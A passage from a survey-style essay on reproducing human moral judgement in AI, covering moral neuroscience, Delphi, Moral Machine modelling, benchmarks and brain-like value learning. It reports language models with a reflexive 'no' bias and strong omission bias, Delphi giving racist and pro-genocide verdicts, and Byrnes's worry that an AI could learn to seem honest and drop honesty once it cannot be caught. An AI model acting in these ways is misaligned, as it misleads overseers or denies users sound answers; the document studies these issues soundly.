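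Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to judge each dilemma twice, first quickly while doing a distracting task, and then with time to think. Most people who ended up with a utilitarian answer had already given it the first time, and deliberation seldom changed an answer. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated an aversion to killing from a preference for doing nothing, and found that time pressure increased only the preference for doing nothing.

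The patient studies still support the claim that emotion affects these judgements, but the behavioural studies cast more doubt on the claim that utilitarian answers require slow reasoning. An engineer who built a fast emotional module and a slow utilitarian one, as the theory seems to suggest, might copy a division that many people do not have.

### General capacities put to moral use

Greene's results encouraged philosophers who hold that moral judgement rests on emotion. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May used much of the same evidence to defend the rival view that moral judgement rests on reasoning. He counts unconscious inference as reasoning, so he does not have to claim that people calmly work out their moral views.

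He first points out that vmPFC patients struggle with many non-moral decisions, even which kind of apple to buy. They seem to lack the slight positive or negative feelings that help other people choose. Such feelings also contribute to purely factual beliefs. People with Capgras syndrome insist that impostors have replaced their relatives, apparently because familiar faces no longer feel familiar. If all reasoning depends on such feelings, their presence in moral judgement doesn't show that morality is distinctively emotional.

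May then argues that moral judgement relies on general capacities for inferring what an act will cause, what the person intended, and which rules apply. The evidence is strongest for intention. In one story, Grace puts what she believes is poison in her friend's coffee, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. When people judge such failed attempts, they show high activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), a region towards the back of the brain that helps people work out what others believe and want. When researchers disrupted people's TPJ with magnetic pulses, they judged failed attempts less harshly. The same region also helps people follow a dance partner or intimidate an opponent at football.

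Studies that record electrical activity from the scalp suggest that people register whether a harm was intentional within about 60 milliseconds. A few hundred milliseconds later, the amygdala, a brain structure that assesses how significant things are, seems to pass an evaluation to the prefrontal cortex, which combines it with information about outcomes.

May concedes that most of these studies concern harm, and that neuroscience cannot yet settle whether the fast processes are inference or only computation. But the claim that the brain has no dedicated moral region is well supported, and Greene, who disagrees with May on other matters, accepts it too. In *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, Greene (2018) compares moral thinking to vehicles. A motorcycle and a sailboat share little machinery, and people call both vehicles because of what they are for. In his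 view, the various kinds of moral thinking likewise belong together because they allow otherwise selfish individuals to benefit from living together.

This does not refute Mikhail's theory of an unconscious moral grammar, since a set of rules need not have its own brain region. But we shouldn't expect to find a separate moral component to isolate and copy. Copying human moral judgement would also require copying a good deal of general human intelligence, including the ability to understand other people's minds. May thinks reasoning alone probably wouldn't give an android full moral judgement, because that also requires goals or desires. He expects that an android with those and the right general learning abilities could acquire moral judgement by living among social creatures.

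Copying these general capacities would give a machine the means to learn a human morality, but would not determine what it values, so somebody would still have to choose who teaches it. A slave-owner and an abolitionist could both predict consequences, read intentions and apply rules, but they had learned different rules and differed over whose suffering counted. May's account allows for this, since he argues that moral judgement is reasoning without claiming that the reasoning is good.

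### What people think moral claims are

Porter also wanted neuroscience to explain how people think about metaethics. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking whether people consider moral claims objective, meaning true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, asked people about factual claims, ethical claims, social conventions and matters of taste. They told participants that somebody disagreed with them and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was. Participants treated ethical claims as almost as objective as factual ones and clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. Their answers also varied between ethical issues. They were more likely to treat the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective than the wrongness of abortion, even when they had firm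 views about abortion.

Answers to the question about mistakes are ambiguous. Someone who says that neither side in a dispute about abortion has to be mistaken may mean that there is no objective truth about it, that nobody can be sure of the truth, or that the other person is probably imagining different circumstances. She may also say it only to be polite.

To reduce misunderstandings, Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, trained people in metaethical distinctions before asking for their views and checked that they had understood. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own moral beliefs and on those that dominate their culture. The training makes these answers easier to interpret, but it may also have led people to form new opinions. Someone copying ordinary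 metaethical thinking would have to choose between untrained answers that may rest on confusion and trained answers that may not reflect what people thought before the study.

Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) used both ratings and brain scans in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*. Participants rated moral claims as more like preferences than like facts. Reading moral claims and reading preferences also produced similar brain activity, especially in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people. Moral claims and facts produced no activity in common.

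Further analysis by Theriault and colleagues suggests that moral claims and preferences both make readers think about minds, so the brain need not be treating morality as a matter of preference. A reader may wonder what sort of person would say "eating meat is wrong" or "pasta tastes better than pizza", even if she thinks the first claim is a fact.

In 2020 the same group reanalyzed these data, comparing the moral claims with one another. Brain regions involved in thinking about minds were more active for claims that people rated as preference-like and less active for claims they rated as fact-like. The researchers suggested that these regions respond to unpredictable social information. People tend to agree about the moral claims they consider fact-like, so they may find those claims less surprising. On this reading, the scans partly reflect how controversial a claim is, which is different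 from reflecting a theory of what makes it true.

Ordinary people may also have no settled metaethical view. Michael Gill (2009), in *Indeterminacy and Variability in Meta-Ethics*, argued that ordinary moral talk may be too varied and indefinite to support either side in philosophers' disputes about it. Don Loeb (2008) raised the possibility that ordinary moral thought is incoherent because it is committed both to objectivity and to its absence. The surveys fit Gill's suggestion fairly well, since the answers change with the issue and with the way researchers ask. They don't prove it, because bad questions could produce unstable answers from people with definite views.

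Porter wanted to copy the mental architecture behind people's metaethical opinions. This included automating how a person who is losing an argument about meat decides whether to give up her view, look for an exception or stop talking about it. These surveys measure only the opinions, and the scans measure brain activity while people read sentences, so neither shows how people make that decision.

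### From brain activity to a program

Even for moral judgement, knowing which brain regions are active falls far short of knowing what they compute. Greene's first scanner took an image every two seconds and divided the brain into cubes 3.75 millimetres wide, each large enough to hold a million or more nerve cells. Cells in the same cube can do different jobs, and scalp recordings suggest that much of a moral judgement could be over before the next image.

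Researchers have also changed their minds about what the regions do. In 2001, Greene took activity in the areas that responded to personal dilemmas as a sign of emotion. Neuroscientists now recognise most of these areas as part of the "default mode network", which is active when people remember the past or imagine scenes. Researchers once treated the vmPFC as a source of gut feelings, but many now think it combines those feelings with other considerations to reach a decision. A programmer would have written different code for each interpretation of the same measurements.

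Lesion studies have a similar limitation. They show that people need a brain region to judge normally, but not whether the region produces a feeling, passes the feeling on or weighs it against something else. Damage to the region could change people's verdicts in the same way in each case.

Most published results are also averages over groups. Suppose half of a group would always push the man off the footbridge and half never would. A machine built to match the group's average would push half the time, which nobody in the group does. Rueda (2021), in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner*, adds that hypothetical dilemmas in a scanner are a poor guide to everyday morality. Researchers who wanted to copy a particular person would need many judgements from that person, preferably about situations she might face.

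Taken together, the findings suggest a rough flow chart of how someone judges a case such as Footbridge, with a large gap at every stage:

1. She works out who is doing what to whom. She also supplies facts that the story leaves out, for example that a man pushed off a bridge will drop and not float. Researchers have a limited understanding of how the brain represents any of this.
2. She infers what the person intends and what will happen next. The TPJ helps with intentions, but its activity doesn't reveal the method it uses.
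3. She assigns a value to the act, probably with help from the amygdala. Which acts get which values depends on what she has learned, and scans do not provide a list. Some researchers have proposed learning algorithms for this stage, including accounts with three separate valuation systems.
4. She weighs the act against its outcome, apparently using the vmPFC. The weights are unknown and presumably differ between people.
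5. She may reconsider her first response, with help from the DLPFC. Nobody can yet say reliably when she will do so, and the studies of fast and slow answers suggest that she often won't.

A programmer could fill these gaps with plausible inventions and get a program that runs. It might even match people's ratings of trolley cases, but that would not show that the inventions resemble anything in the brain.

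In 2018, Greene made much the same complaint about his own field. Brain data can point to an emotional response and a competing rule about costs and benefits, but he found nothing in them specifically about a trolley, a footbridge or five lives. Behavioural researchers knew that people distinguish harmful acts from harmful omissions, yet he wrote that "we currently have no idea" how to program or train such features into a machine. Language models developed since then can keep track of who pushed whom with little trouble. Their developers gave them that ability mainly by training them on enormous amounts of text, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how people do it.

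## Training systems on people's moral judgements, and testing the copy

The simplest way to copy human moral judgement also requires no neuroscience. A developer collects people's verdicts on a large number of cases and adjusts a program until its verdicts match theirs. The developer doesn't need to know how people reached their verdicts, but some of those verdicts will be mistaken. Three groups of researchers have built such programs, which handle mistakes in very different ways.

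### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a program that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral verdict. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, and visitors sent it more than four million queries. Some soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

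Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Many of the situations came from Reddit. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, notes that one Reddit forum, "Am I The Asshole", provided all or much of the material for three of the underlying datasets.

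The researchers started with a Google language model that already had some common sense, such as why a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin. They then adjusted its 11 billion parameters until its answers resembled the judgements in the Norm Bank. Whatever Delphi learned about morality is spread across those parameters, so nobody can list its principles by inspecting them.

Delphi's answers agreed with people's judgements 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training. The general language model GPT-3 scored 60.2%, and GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach language models morality explicitly. But GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the researchers put sample questions and answers, never more than 30, in its prompt. So few examples can hardly teach morality, and they probably showed GPT-3 what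 kind of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data, so the underlying language model must already have contained most of what it needed to pass.

Delphi has some protection against careless judgements, because if one person in twenty calls a kind act rude, the program scores best by matching the other nineteen. But as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't protect it against a prejudice that most of the twenty share. To look for such prejudices, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everybody should have every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers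 changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the apparent bias may have been a description of the rights people lack in practice.

They also tried two repairs. For the first, they selected about 78,000 queries from the website, many about race, gender or religion, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections lowered the disagreement from 1.3% to 0.7%. The corrections came from another crowd, but the researchers had chosen the topics.

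The second repair added rules. A program splits a description such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts and rewords it. It collects verdicts on each piece from Delphi and from hand-written versions of ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then marks the verdicts that contradict one another and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest conflicts. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on provocative queries from the website but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank, so the corrected program matches the crowd slightly less well on everyday cases.

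### Inferring principles from choices

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) aimed for a more compact model than Delphi. They wanted to explain how a child who sees a few adults make a few decisions ends up with views about people she has never met. They propose that she works out how much weight the adults give to certain principles, rather than memorising their decisions.

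The model has six principles, each a reason to count somebody's welfare: that the person is oneself, a relative, a member of one's group, someone with whom one exchanges favours, a member of a wider cooperative community, or simply a person. How much someone matters to the decision-maker is the sum of the weights that apply, plus any personal feeling about them:

value of person *j* = personal feeling about *j* + sum of the weights of the principles that apply to *j*

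Suppose a woman gives kinship a weight of 0.5 and being a person a weight of 0.1, and has no special feelings about anyone. Her brother counts for 0.6 and a stranger for 0.1. She can give her brother one unit of welfare or the stranger three. The first option is worth 0.6 to her and the second 0.3, so she prefers to help her brother.

People do not always choose what they prefer, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

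P(helps brother) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × 0.3))

β measures how reliably her choices follow her values. She helps her brother 95% of the time if β is 10, but only 57% of the time if it is 1. An observer can infer her weights by using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible set after every choice. The model also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so the observer can make a reasonable guess about a member they have rarely seen.

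At this stage, an error is a choice that goes against the person's own weights. If the woman helps the stranger once in twenty times, the model treats it as noise, but if she helps half the time, the model's estimate of her weights changes. This is roughly the linguist's distinction between competence and performance, written as a formula. It has the same weakness, which is that the model counts anything she does consistently as part of her values, whether or not she would defend it.

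Another problem is that the list of principles doesn't distinguish harming someone from letting harm happen, so the model cannot represent the action principle. If the woman refuses to harm one person to save two, the model has to treat her refusal as noise or wrongly infer that she cares more about some of the people than others. It may then predict her choices badly when she faces the same people in a different situation.

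Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 agents. The learner quickly worked out the values of her family and group but remained uncertain about those of outsiders, whom she seldom saw. Because the agents made their choices by the model's own rules, the test shows that the method can recover values from people who choose as the model assumes, but not that real people choose that way.

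In the model, a learner's own values can also change in two ways. She can move the weights she gives people towards those of people she values, as a child does with a parent, or she can adjust them to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who is escaping slavery, although the values Huck grew up with give Jim little weight. To reduce the mismatch, Huck can give more weight to people outside his own group, and his concern may then extend to others he has never met.

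Both mechanisms can also reduce a learner's concern for others. A learner who admires a demagogue copies narrower values, and one who comes to hate a single outsider may end up caring less about everyone. The father of a gay son could resolve the mismatch between his prejudice and his love by dropping the prejudice or by loving his son less. The calculation rewards consistency, so it does not favour the first outcome.

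### Separating noise from patterns

With enough data, researchers can let a program look for patterns before they choose any principles. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a driverless car should kill when it couldn't avoid killing someone. The site collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses ideas from the model of moral learning to generalise from human judgements about what such cars should do. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses about 15 million of the Moral Machine decisions to find what a simple theory of moral judgement leaves out.

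Their simple theory gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. It added up the values on each side of the road, then subtracted a penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve and another if the pedestrians were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on the same decisions. It had over 3,000 parameters and no built-in theory, so it could pick up almost any regular pattern.

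Psychologists would normally improve the simple theory by examining the cases where it disagrees most with the data. The largest disagreement in this dataset was over a car heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The theory predicted that 11.5% of people would let the car kill the humans, but 99.4% of the 649 participants did. Agrawal and colleagues then checked 44 similar dilemmas, and between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans in each. The network had predicted 16.8% for the original dilemma, and the researchers concluded that the data for it were wrong.

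They were probably right, but "noise" is an odd name for the problem. If about 17% of people would kill the humans, a random sample of 649 should almost always come within five percentage points of that. A recording fault, or somebody who answered the same question hundreds of times, seems more likely than chance. The network's predictions didn't follow the recorded answers because the case didn't resemble its neighbours, and they might also miss a sincere judgement about a case that really is unlike the others.

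Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network instead of with the raw data. If the network can predict a judgement that the theory gets wrong, the theory's error is unlikely to be due to noise. Most of the largest gaps involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. The theory's penalties added up to more than the difference in value between the human and the animal, so it often predicted that people would sacrifice the human, but most people did not. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, looked for the next set of gaps, and repeated this until the theory and the network performed about equally well.

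| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values, penalties and four rounds of added rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows the highest accuracy possible for a program that doesn't know who is answering. If 70% of people swerve in some dilemma, such a program can be right at most 70% of the time.

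The added rules were more interesting than the extra percentage point of accuracy. One concerned illegal crossing, which people penalised less in a group of children than in a group that included an adult. Criminal law makes a similar distinction, because a child may not understand that an act is wrong. The participants may never have put this into words, but many of them would probably accept it as a principle.

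The general preference for humans over animals did not fully cover criminals, so the researchers needed another rule for them. In a follow-up experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than for other humans. Some participants might defend this difference because the criminal has done wrong, while others might be ashamed of it.

The last pattern looks more like a mistake. When there was no crossing signal, people seemed to give women and athletes the benefit of the doubt about whether they were crossing legally. They treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to save the first group and adjusted their guesses about the facts to justify doing so. The method found all three patterns in the same way, and anyone who used the finished model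 as a copy of human morality would be using all three.

### What averaging removes

A little algebra explains why more data does not help with such patterns. Suppose that every person's rating of an act is made up of three parts:

rating = correct rating + shared error + personal slip

If the slips are random, some raise ratings and others lower them, so they mostly cancel out in an average. On a seven-point scale, if slips typically shift a rating by 1.5 points, they would shift the average of 10,000 people's ratings by only about 0.015 points. Averaging does not reduce the shared error. An average of ten million ratings would still include all of it, and would look even more trustworthy.

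Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler version of this equation, in which each observation is a true pattern plus noise. The "true" pattern is what people reliably do, which is the right target for a psychologist. But someone choosing an AI's values needs to separate the first two parts of the rating, which this pattern combines, and the average alone isn't enough to do that.

Averaging can also remove judgements worth keeping. If a few people in 1800 opposed slavery in a country where nearly everyone else accepted it, a program trained to match the majority would have treated their views as noise.

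### Language models add errors of their own

Large language models are also trained on human judgement, though less directly. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then reward the answers that people rate highly. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, compares this with the way people absorb their culture and respond to social pressure. People also learn reasons for acting well, and sometimes use those reasons to reject what their culture taught them. He argues that developers do not explicitly build this ability into the models, although it might emerge from training.

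*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that some biases were stronger in language models than in people, although one might expect a model trained in this way to have roughly the same biases as the people it learned from. The study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When the choice was between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When saving more people or doing more good required breaking a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

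A model that applies the action principle more strictly than people do might be more principled than they are, or might repeat their mistake more often, depending on whether one regards the human version as a principle or an error.

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that is much harder to defend. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth and when asked whether the doctor should keep it from him. People did not show this bias. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and comparisons between models suggested that they came from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an agreeable chatbot. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effects may well have changed, but the results show that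 a copy can pick up errors that were not in the people it copied.

### Testing whether the copy predicts people's verdicts

The obvious way to test a copy is to hold back some of people's verdicts during training and see whether the copy can predict them. This test is easy to run and hard to dispute, provided that somebody checks what counts as a correct prediction. Delphi scored 92.8% on 1,000 cases, with three other crowdworkers judging whether each answer was plausible. Both "it's rude" and "it's okay" could be plausible verdicts on ignoring a friend's phone call, so Delphi could pass without matching the original person's verdict.

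Most everyday cases are also easy. A program can score well by rating helping as good and stealing as bad, so a high score is little evidence of how it handles cases where those ideas conflict. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 harder cases by adding details to simple acts. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction. Both the direction and the size of the change matched in 74.5% of cases. Compared with the headline figure, these results are better evidence that Delphi had learned something about how details matter, although its makers also wrote the test.

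The greater difficulty is that a program scored on how well it predicts people's moral judgements is rewarded for copying their errors. It gets full marks for predicting that people will save the dog before the criminal, and loses marks if it corrects that prejudice. A formal proof about inferring values from behaviour shows that even a perfect predictor would not settle what people value.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build a test that avoids this by scoring the copy against the correct verdicts instead of people's. A benchmark consists of a set of cases and a way of scoring the answers, so somebody has to decide which answers are correct. Even for ordinary images, some of the most widely used datasets have an average label error rate of 3.3%. If a photograph of a dog is labelled as a cat, anyone can look at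 it again, but there is no equally simple way to settle whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge.

LaCroix and Luccioni particularly object to using moral dilemmas as test questions. Philosophers invented these cases to show where moral theories give different answers, so anyone who marks one answer as correct is taking a side between the theories. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that existing attempts at a moral benchmark assume moral realism without defending it, and that a benchmark would be impossible even if realism were true, because the situations a system meets in the real world are so varied. They would prefer developers to talk about values and to say whose values they mean.

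The argument seems right about dilemmas like the footbridge case, but less convincing about cases on which nearly every moral theory agrees. If an AI recommends torturing a child for fun, a developer can record a failure without first settling the nature of moral facts. Developers could use a benchmark of such cases to identify terrible systems, but not to certify good ones or choose between two reasonable answers.

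The objection also doesn't rule out testing a copy against people's verdicts, as long as the developer describes the result modestly. Others can check a claim such as "This program matches what these Americans said in 2021." Delphi's answer that eating with the left hand is normal in India is wrong, because many people there find it offensive, but it may still accurately copy what the American crowdworkers assumed.

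### Asking people whether they agree

Another test shows people the verdict that the copy predicted for them and asks whether they endorse it. This could catch some errors that checking the copy's predictions would miss. Suppose a copy correctly predicts that a man will save a dog before a criminal. When someone shows him the pattern in his choices, he might say that he ought to have saved the criminal. If he rejects a verdict that the copy predicted correctly, its makers have some evidence about which part of his judgement he regards as a mistake.

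People may be too willing to agree, though. Participants in the experiment with swapped photographs defended choices they had not made. Someone who reads a confident account of her own moral views could make the same mistake, especially if a fluent chatbot wrote it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from a *New York Times* ethics columnist. The ratings alone cannot show whether the advice was excellent or just well written.

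In a more careful test, researchers could first ask for a person's own verdict. Weeks later, they could show her the copy's predicted verdict and its opposite, each with an equally good argument, without revealing which was the copy's. If she still picked the prediction, flattery and fluency would be less likely to explain her choice. But she and the copy could still share an error, as a slave-owner would with a copy that predicted his views on slavery.

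### Checking what the verdict depends on

A copy might also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the Moral Machine study, the improved theory and the neural network predicted equally well, although one used readable rules and the other thousands of numbers. Researchers can investigate how a program reaches its verdicts by changing one detail of a case at a time, as Cushman and colleagues did with people, and checking whether the verdict depends on the details that matter.

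Delphi does badly on an informal version of this test. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. A person who worried about waste would probably have objected before the amount reached $15 billion. Each of the first three answers might look acceptable on its own, so a test that scored them separately could miss the problem.

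Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who identified the facsimile problem, proposed a more demanding version in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), using cases that resemble a familiar wrong but lack the feature that makes it wrong. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. Someone might reasonably worry about a child whose grandfather is also its biological father. But a model that objects to the donation as incest has reacted to the resemblance, since no relatives have sex. Unusual cases are useful because the answer is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

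These tests still require someone to decide which features ought to matter. This is easy for obvious distractions, such as the wording of a question, but for other features it brings back the disagreement that the tests were meant to avoid. For example, a researcher who thinks physical contact is morally irrelevant would mark a model down for following the contact principle, even though many people follow it.

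A faithful copy of the woman in the drowning case would share any bad reasons she had, so it needs one score for how closely it resembles her and another for how well it judges.

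## Rebuilding the brain mechanisms that produce human values

A program trained on people's moral judgments picks up their prejudices along with their principles. Some researchers would rather copy whatever makes people care about things. They hope this source is simpler than the judgments it produces, and that engineers could leave out its unwanted parts. They disagree about what the source is, and so about which parts to leave out.

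### Three valuation systems

Muehlhauser made an early suggestion on LessWrong in 2012. He started from the finding that people do not choose as if they had a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome so that the best choice is always the one with the highest expected score. Perhaps, he suggested, this is because three systems in the brain value the options separately and all three influence the choice. He took the systems from a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan:

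- The model-based system learns what leads to what, then searches through possible courses of action for the one with the best outcome.
- The model-free system stores how well an action has turned out before, without representing the outcome itself.
- The Pavlovian system makes animals approach things like food and withdraw from things like pain, whether or not this helps them.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then finds out that the cheese is poisoned. A model-based rat stops pressing, while a model-free rat continues because the value it has stored for pressing is still high. To illustrate the Pavlovian system, Dayan cited a 1986 experiment by Hershberger in which animals could not help approaching food, even though it receded when they approached and came within reach when they retreated.

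Muehlhauser thought that people might, on reflection, endorse only the values of the model-based system. They could dismiss the other two systems, habit and reflex, as approximations that evolved because planning everything takes too much computation. The model-based system's goals would then count as a person's values, and interference from habit and reflex would count as error. He conceded that nobody knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether the model-based system contains anything like a coherent utility function.

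Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it would make his own proposal for extrapolating human values so much easier. He expected somebody to discover afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. Another reader pointed out that evolution has selected only for what the three systems do together. The planner might badly overrate something without causing harm, as long as a reflex holds it back, so there is little reason to trust the planner alone.

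A third reader feared that people would get a world they had planned but did not enjoy, since much of their fun may come from instinct. Muehlhauser answered that people would want their minds redesigned so that getting what they want gave them pleasure. They might, but redesigning their minds would change the people to fit the values.

Others doubted that the systems are separate. They argued that a plan can include doing whatever worked last time, and that buying the usual brand can be more sensible than spending half an hour comparing it with a new one. One reader who had gone through much of Dayan's chapter thought its evidence for the systems was mainly behavioural. Muehlhauser replied that it also contained some neural evidence.

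Huckleberry Finn is a good test of the proposal. In the novel, he sets out to report Jim because he believes it is wrong to help a slave escape, but when he gets the chance he can't do it. If the plan came from his model-based system and the reluctance from habit or reflex, Muehlhauser's rule would keep the plan.

Somebody who isolated the planner would also need to find out where its aims come from. A rat plans its way to the cheese because it is hungry, and in Dayan's description the values of outcomes change with the animal's motivation.

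### Drives that train the rest of the brain

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify. It provides innate drives such as hunger and the aversion to pain, which train the learning subsystem much as an engineer's reward function trains a program.

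An essay on his work in Asterisk describes a difficulty with this division. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires will probably feel ashamed. The steering subsystem helps to produce the shame, but it has no concept of a scientist, and the genes could not have told it which neurons would come to represent one. Byrnes's solution is a loop, which is easiest to follow with his example of a spider:

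1. A large spider comes into view. The steering subsystem has a crude visual system of its own, which detects the spider and triggers a negative reward signal.
2. Circuits in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict this reaction from whatever the person is thinking at the time.
3. Later she has reason to believe that a spider is nearby, though she can't see one. The thought resembles the earlier ones, so the Thought Assessors predict the reaction, and the steering subsystem sends another negative signal.
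4. Concepts that were active just before a reward or punishment come to seem good or bad in themselves. Byrnes calls the result a desire (or a dislike), to distinguish it from the innate drive that trained it.
5. She plans according to her desires, and a desire fades if it stops predicting reward.

The same loop could make her feel bad about a friend's suffering, first when she sees it and later when she only hears about it.

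*Asterisk* lists evidence that brains contain elaborate inborn teaching systems. A 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect detailed evolved circuitry. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron instead of a single reward signal. In mice, researchers have identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animals to seek company. These findings make the general picture plausible, but none is a circuit for human compassion, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has validated the theory's details.

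In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) traces much of human social life to one hypothetical brain circuit. What the circuit rewards depends on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval: their liking or admiration feels good |
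| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: picking a fight feels good |

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers which of these drives to put into a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that learns as people do. He would leave out both drives directed at enemies, and he does not want machines with bloodlust, teenage angst or a desire for status. Muehlhauser separated value from error by asking which system a valuation came from. Byrnes instead sorts the drives themselves, and the engineer does so before the machine has made any judgments.

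A powerful machine driven only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin to make them feel good. Byrnes thinks that the desire for approval keeps people from acting this way, because it develops into pride, respect for other people's preferences and attachment to social norms. For example, most people would not secretly drug an unhappy friend, even if the drug would make the friend happier. The machine would need the right balance of the two drives, and Byrnes does not know what that balance is.

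Approval also has a weakness. Someone who is honest because she imagines people catching her in a lie may stop once nobody can catch her, and people might never be able to catch a superintelligent machine. Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue with himself. On the more hopeful side, he points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they cannot deceive or brainwash. He concludes that pride in one's honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of mind.

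Byrnes compares two ways of becoming a proud wine connoisseur. One man takes up wine because the people he admires love it, and another loves wine first and then comes to admire people who share his taste. Byrnes prefers the second route for machines, because an AGI that started from a desire for approval could learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He would instead make the machine find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and hope that it comes to take pride in working out the truth and telling people about it. He bases this plan partly on his own temperament. He expects it to fail, but the alternatives look worse to him.

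### Values learned from other people

Beren Millidge, who also works on both neuroscience and AI, thinks that innate drives are the wrong place to look. In a speculative essay of 2023, he argued that most of the values anyone would want in an AI are concepts people learn from language and culture. Drives matter a great deal to someone who is starving. Once she has food and shelter, they give her little guidance, and she falls back on her idea of what a person in her position should do. He describes roughly these steps:

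1. A child hears people talk about kindness, cheating and duty. Her brain learns to predict what they will say, much as a language model does, and forms concepts that help it predict.
2. Praise and blame attach good and bad feelings to these concepts. The feelings also spread to other concepts that she often meets in the same company.
3. When she has to decide something, her prefrontal cortex looks for an action that fits the concept of what she should do. With repetition this becomes a habit of thought.

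The spreading in step 2 would explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together, and why propaganda can work by repetition alone. Millidge thinks any mind that keeps learning from what it hears, and has few direct rewards to guide it, must generalise in some such way, so he doesn't consider the spreading simply a fault. He also doesn't believe that a better method would uncover a coherent system of values underneath.

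He would still leave out the basic drives that lead people into temptation. Engineers don't have to give a machine these drives, so it could act on the values people profess instead of copying their behaviour. This favours explicit principles. The woman in the drowning case says that distance does not matter, so a machine with her professed values would save the two distant children. But a slave-owner professed that slavery was acceptable, and a machine that adopted his view might lack even the occasional pang of conscience he felt.

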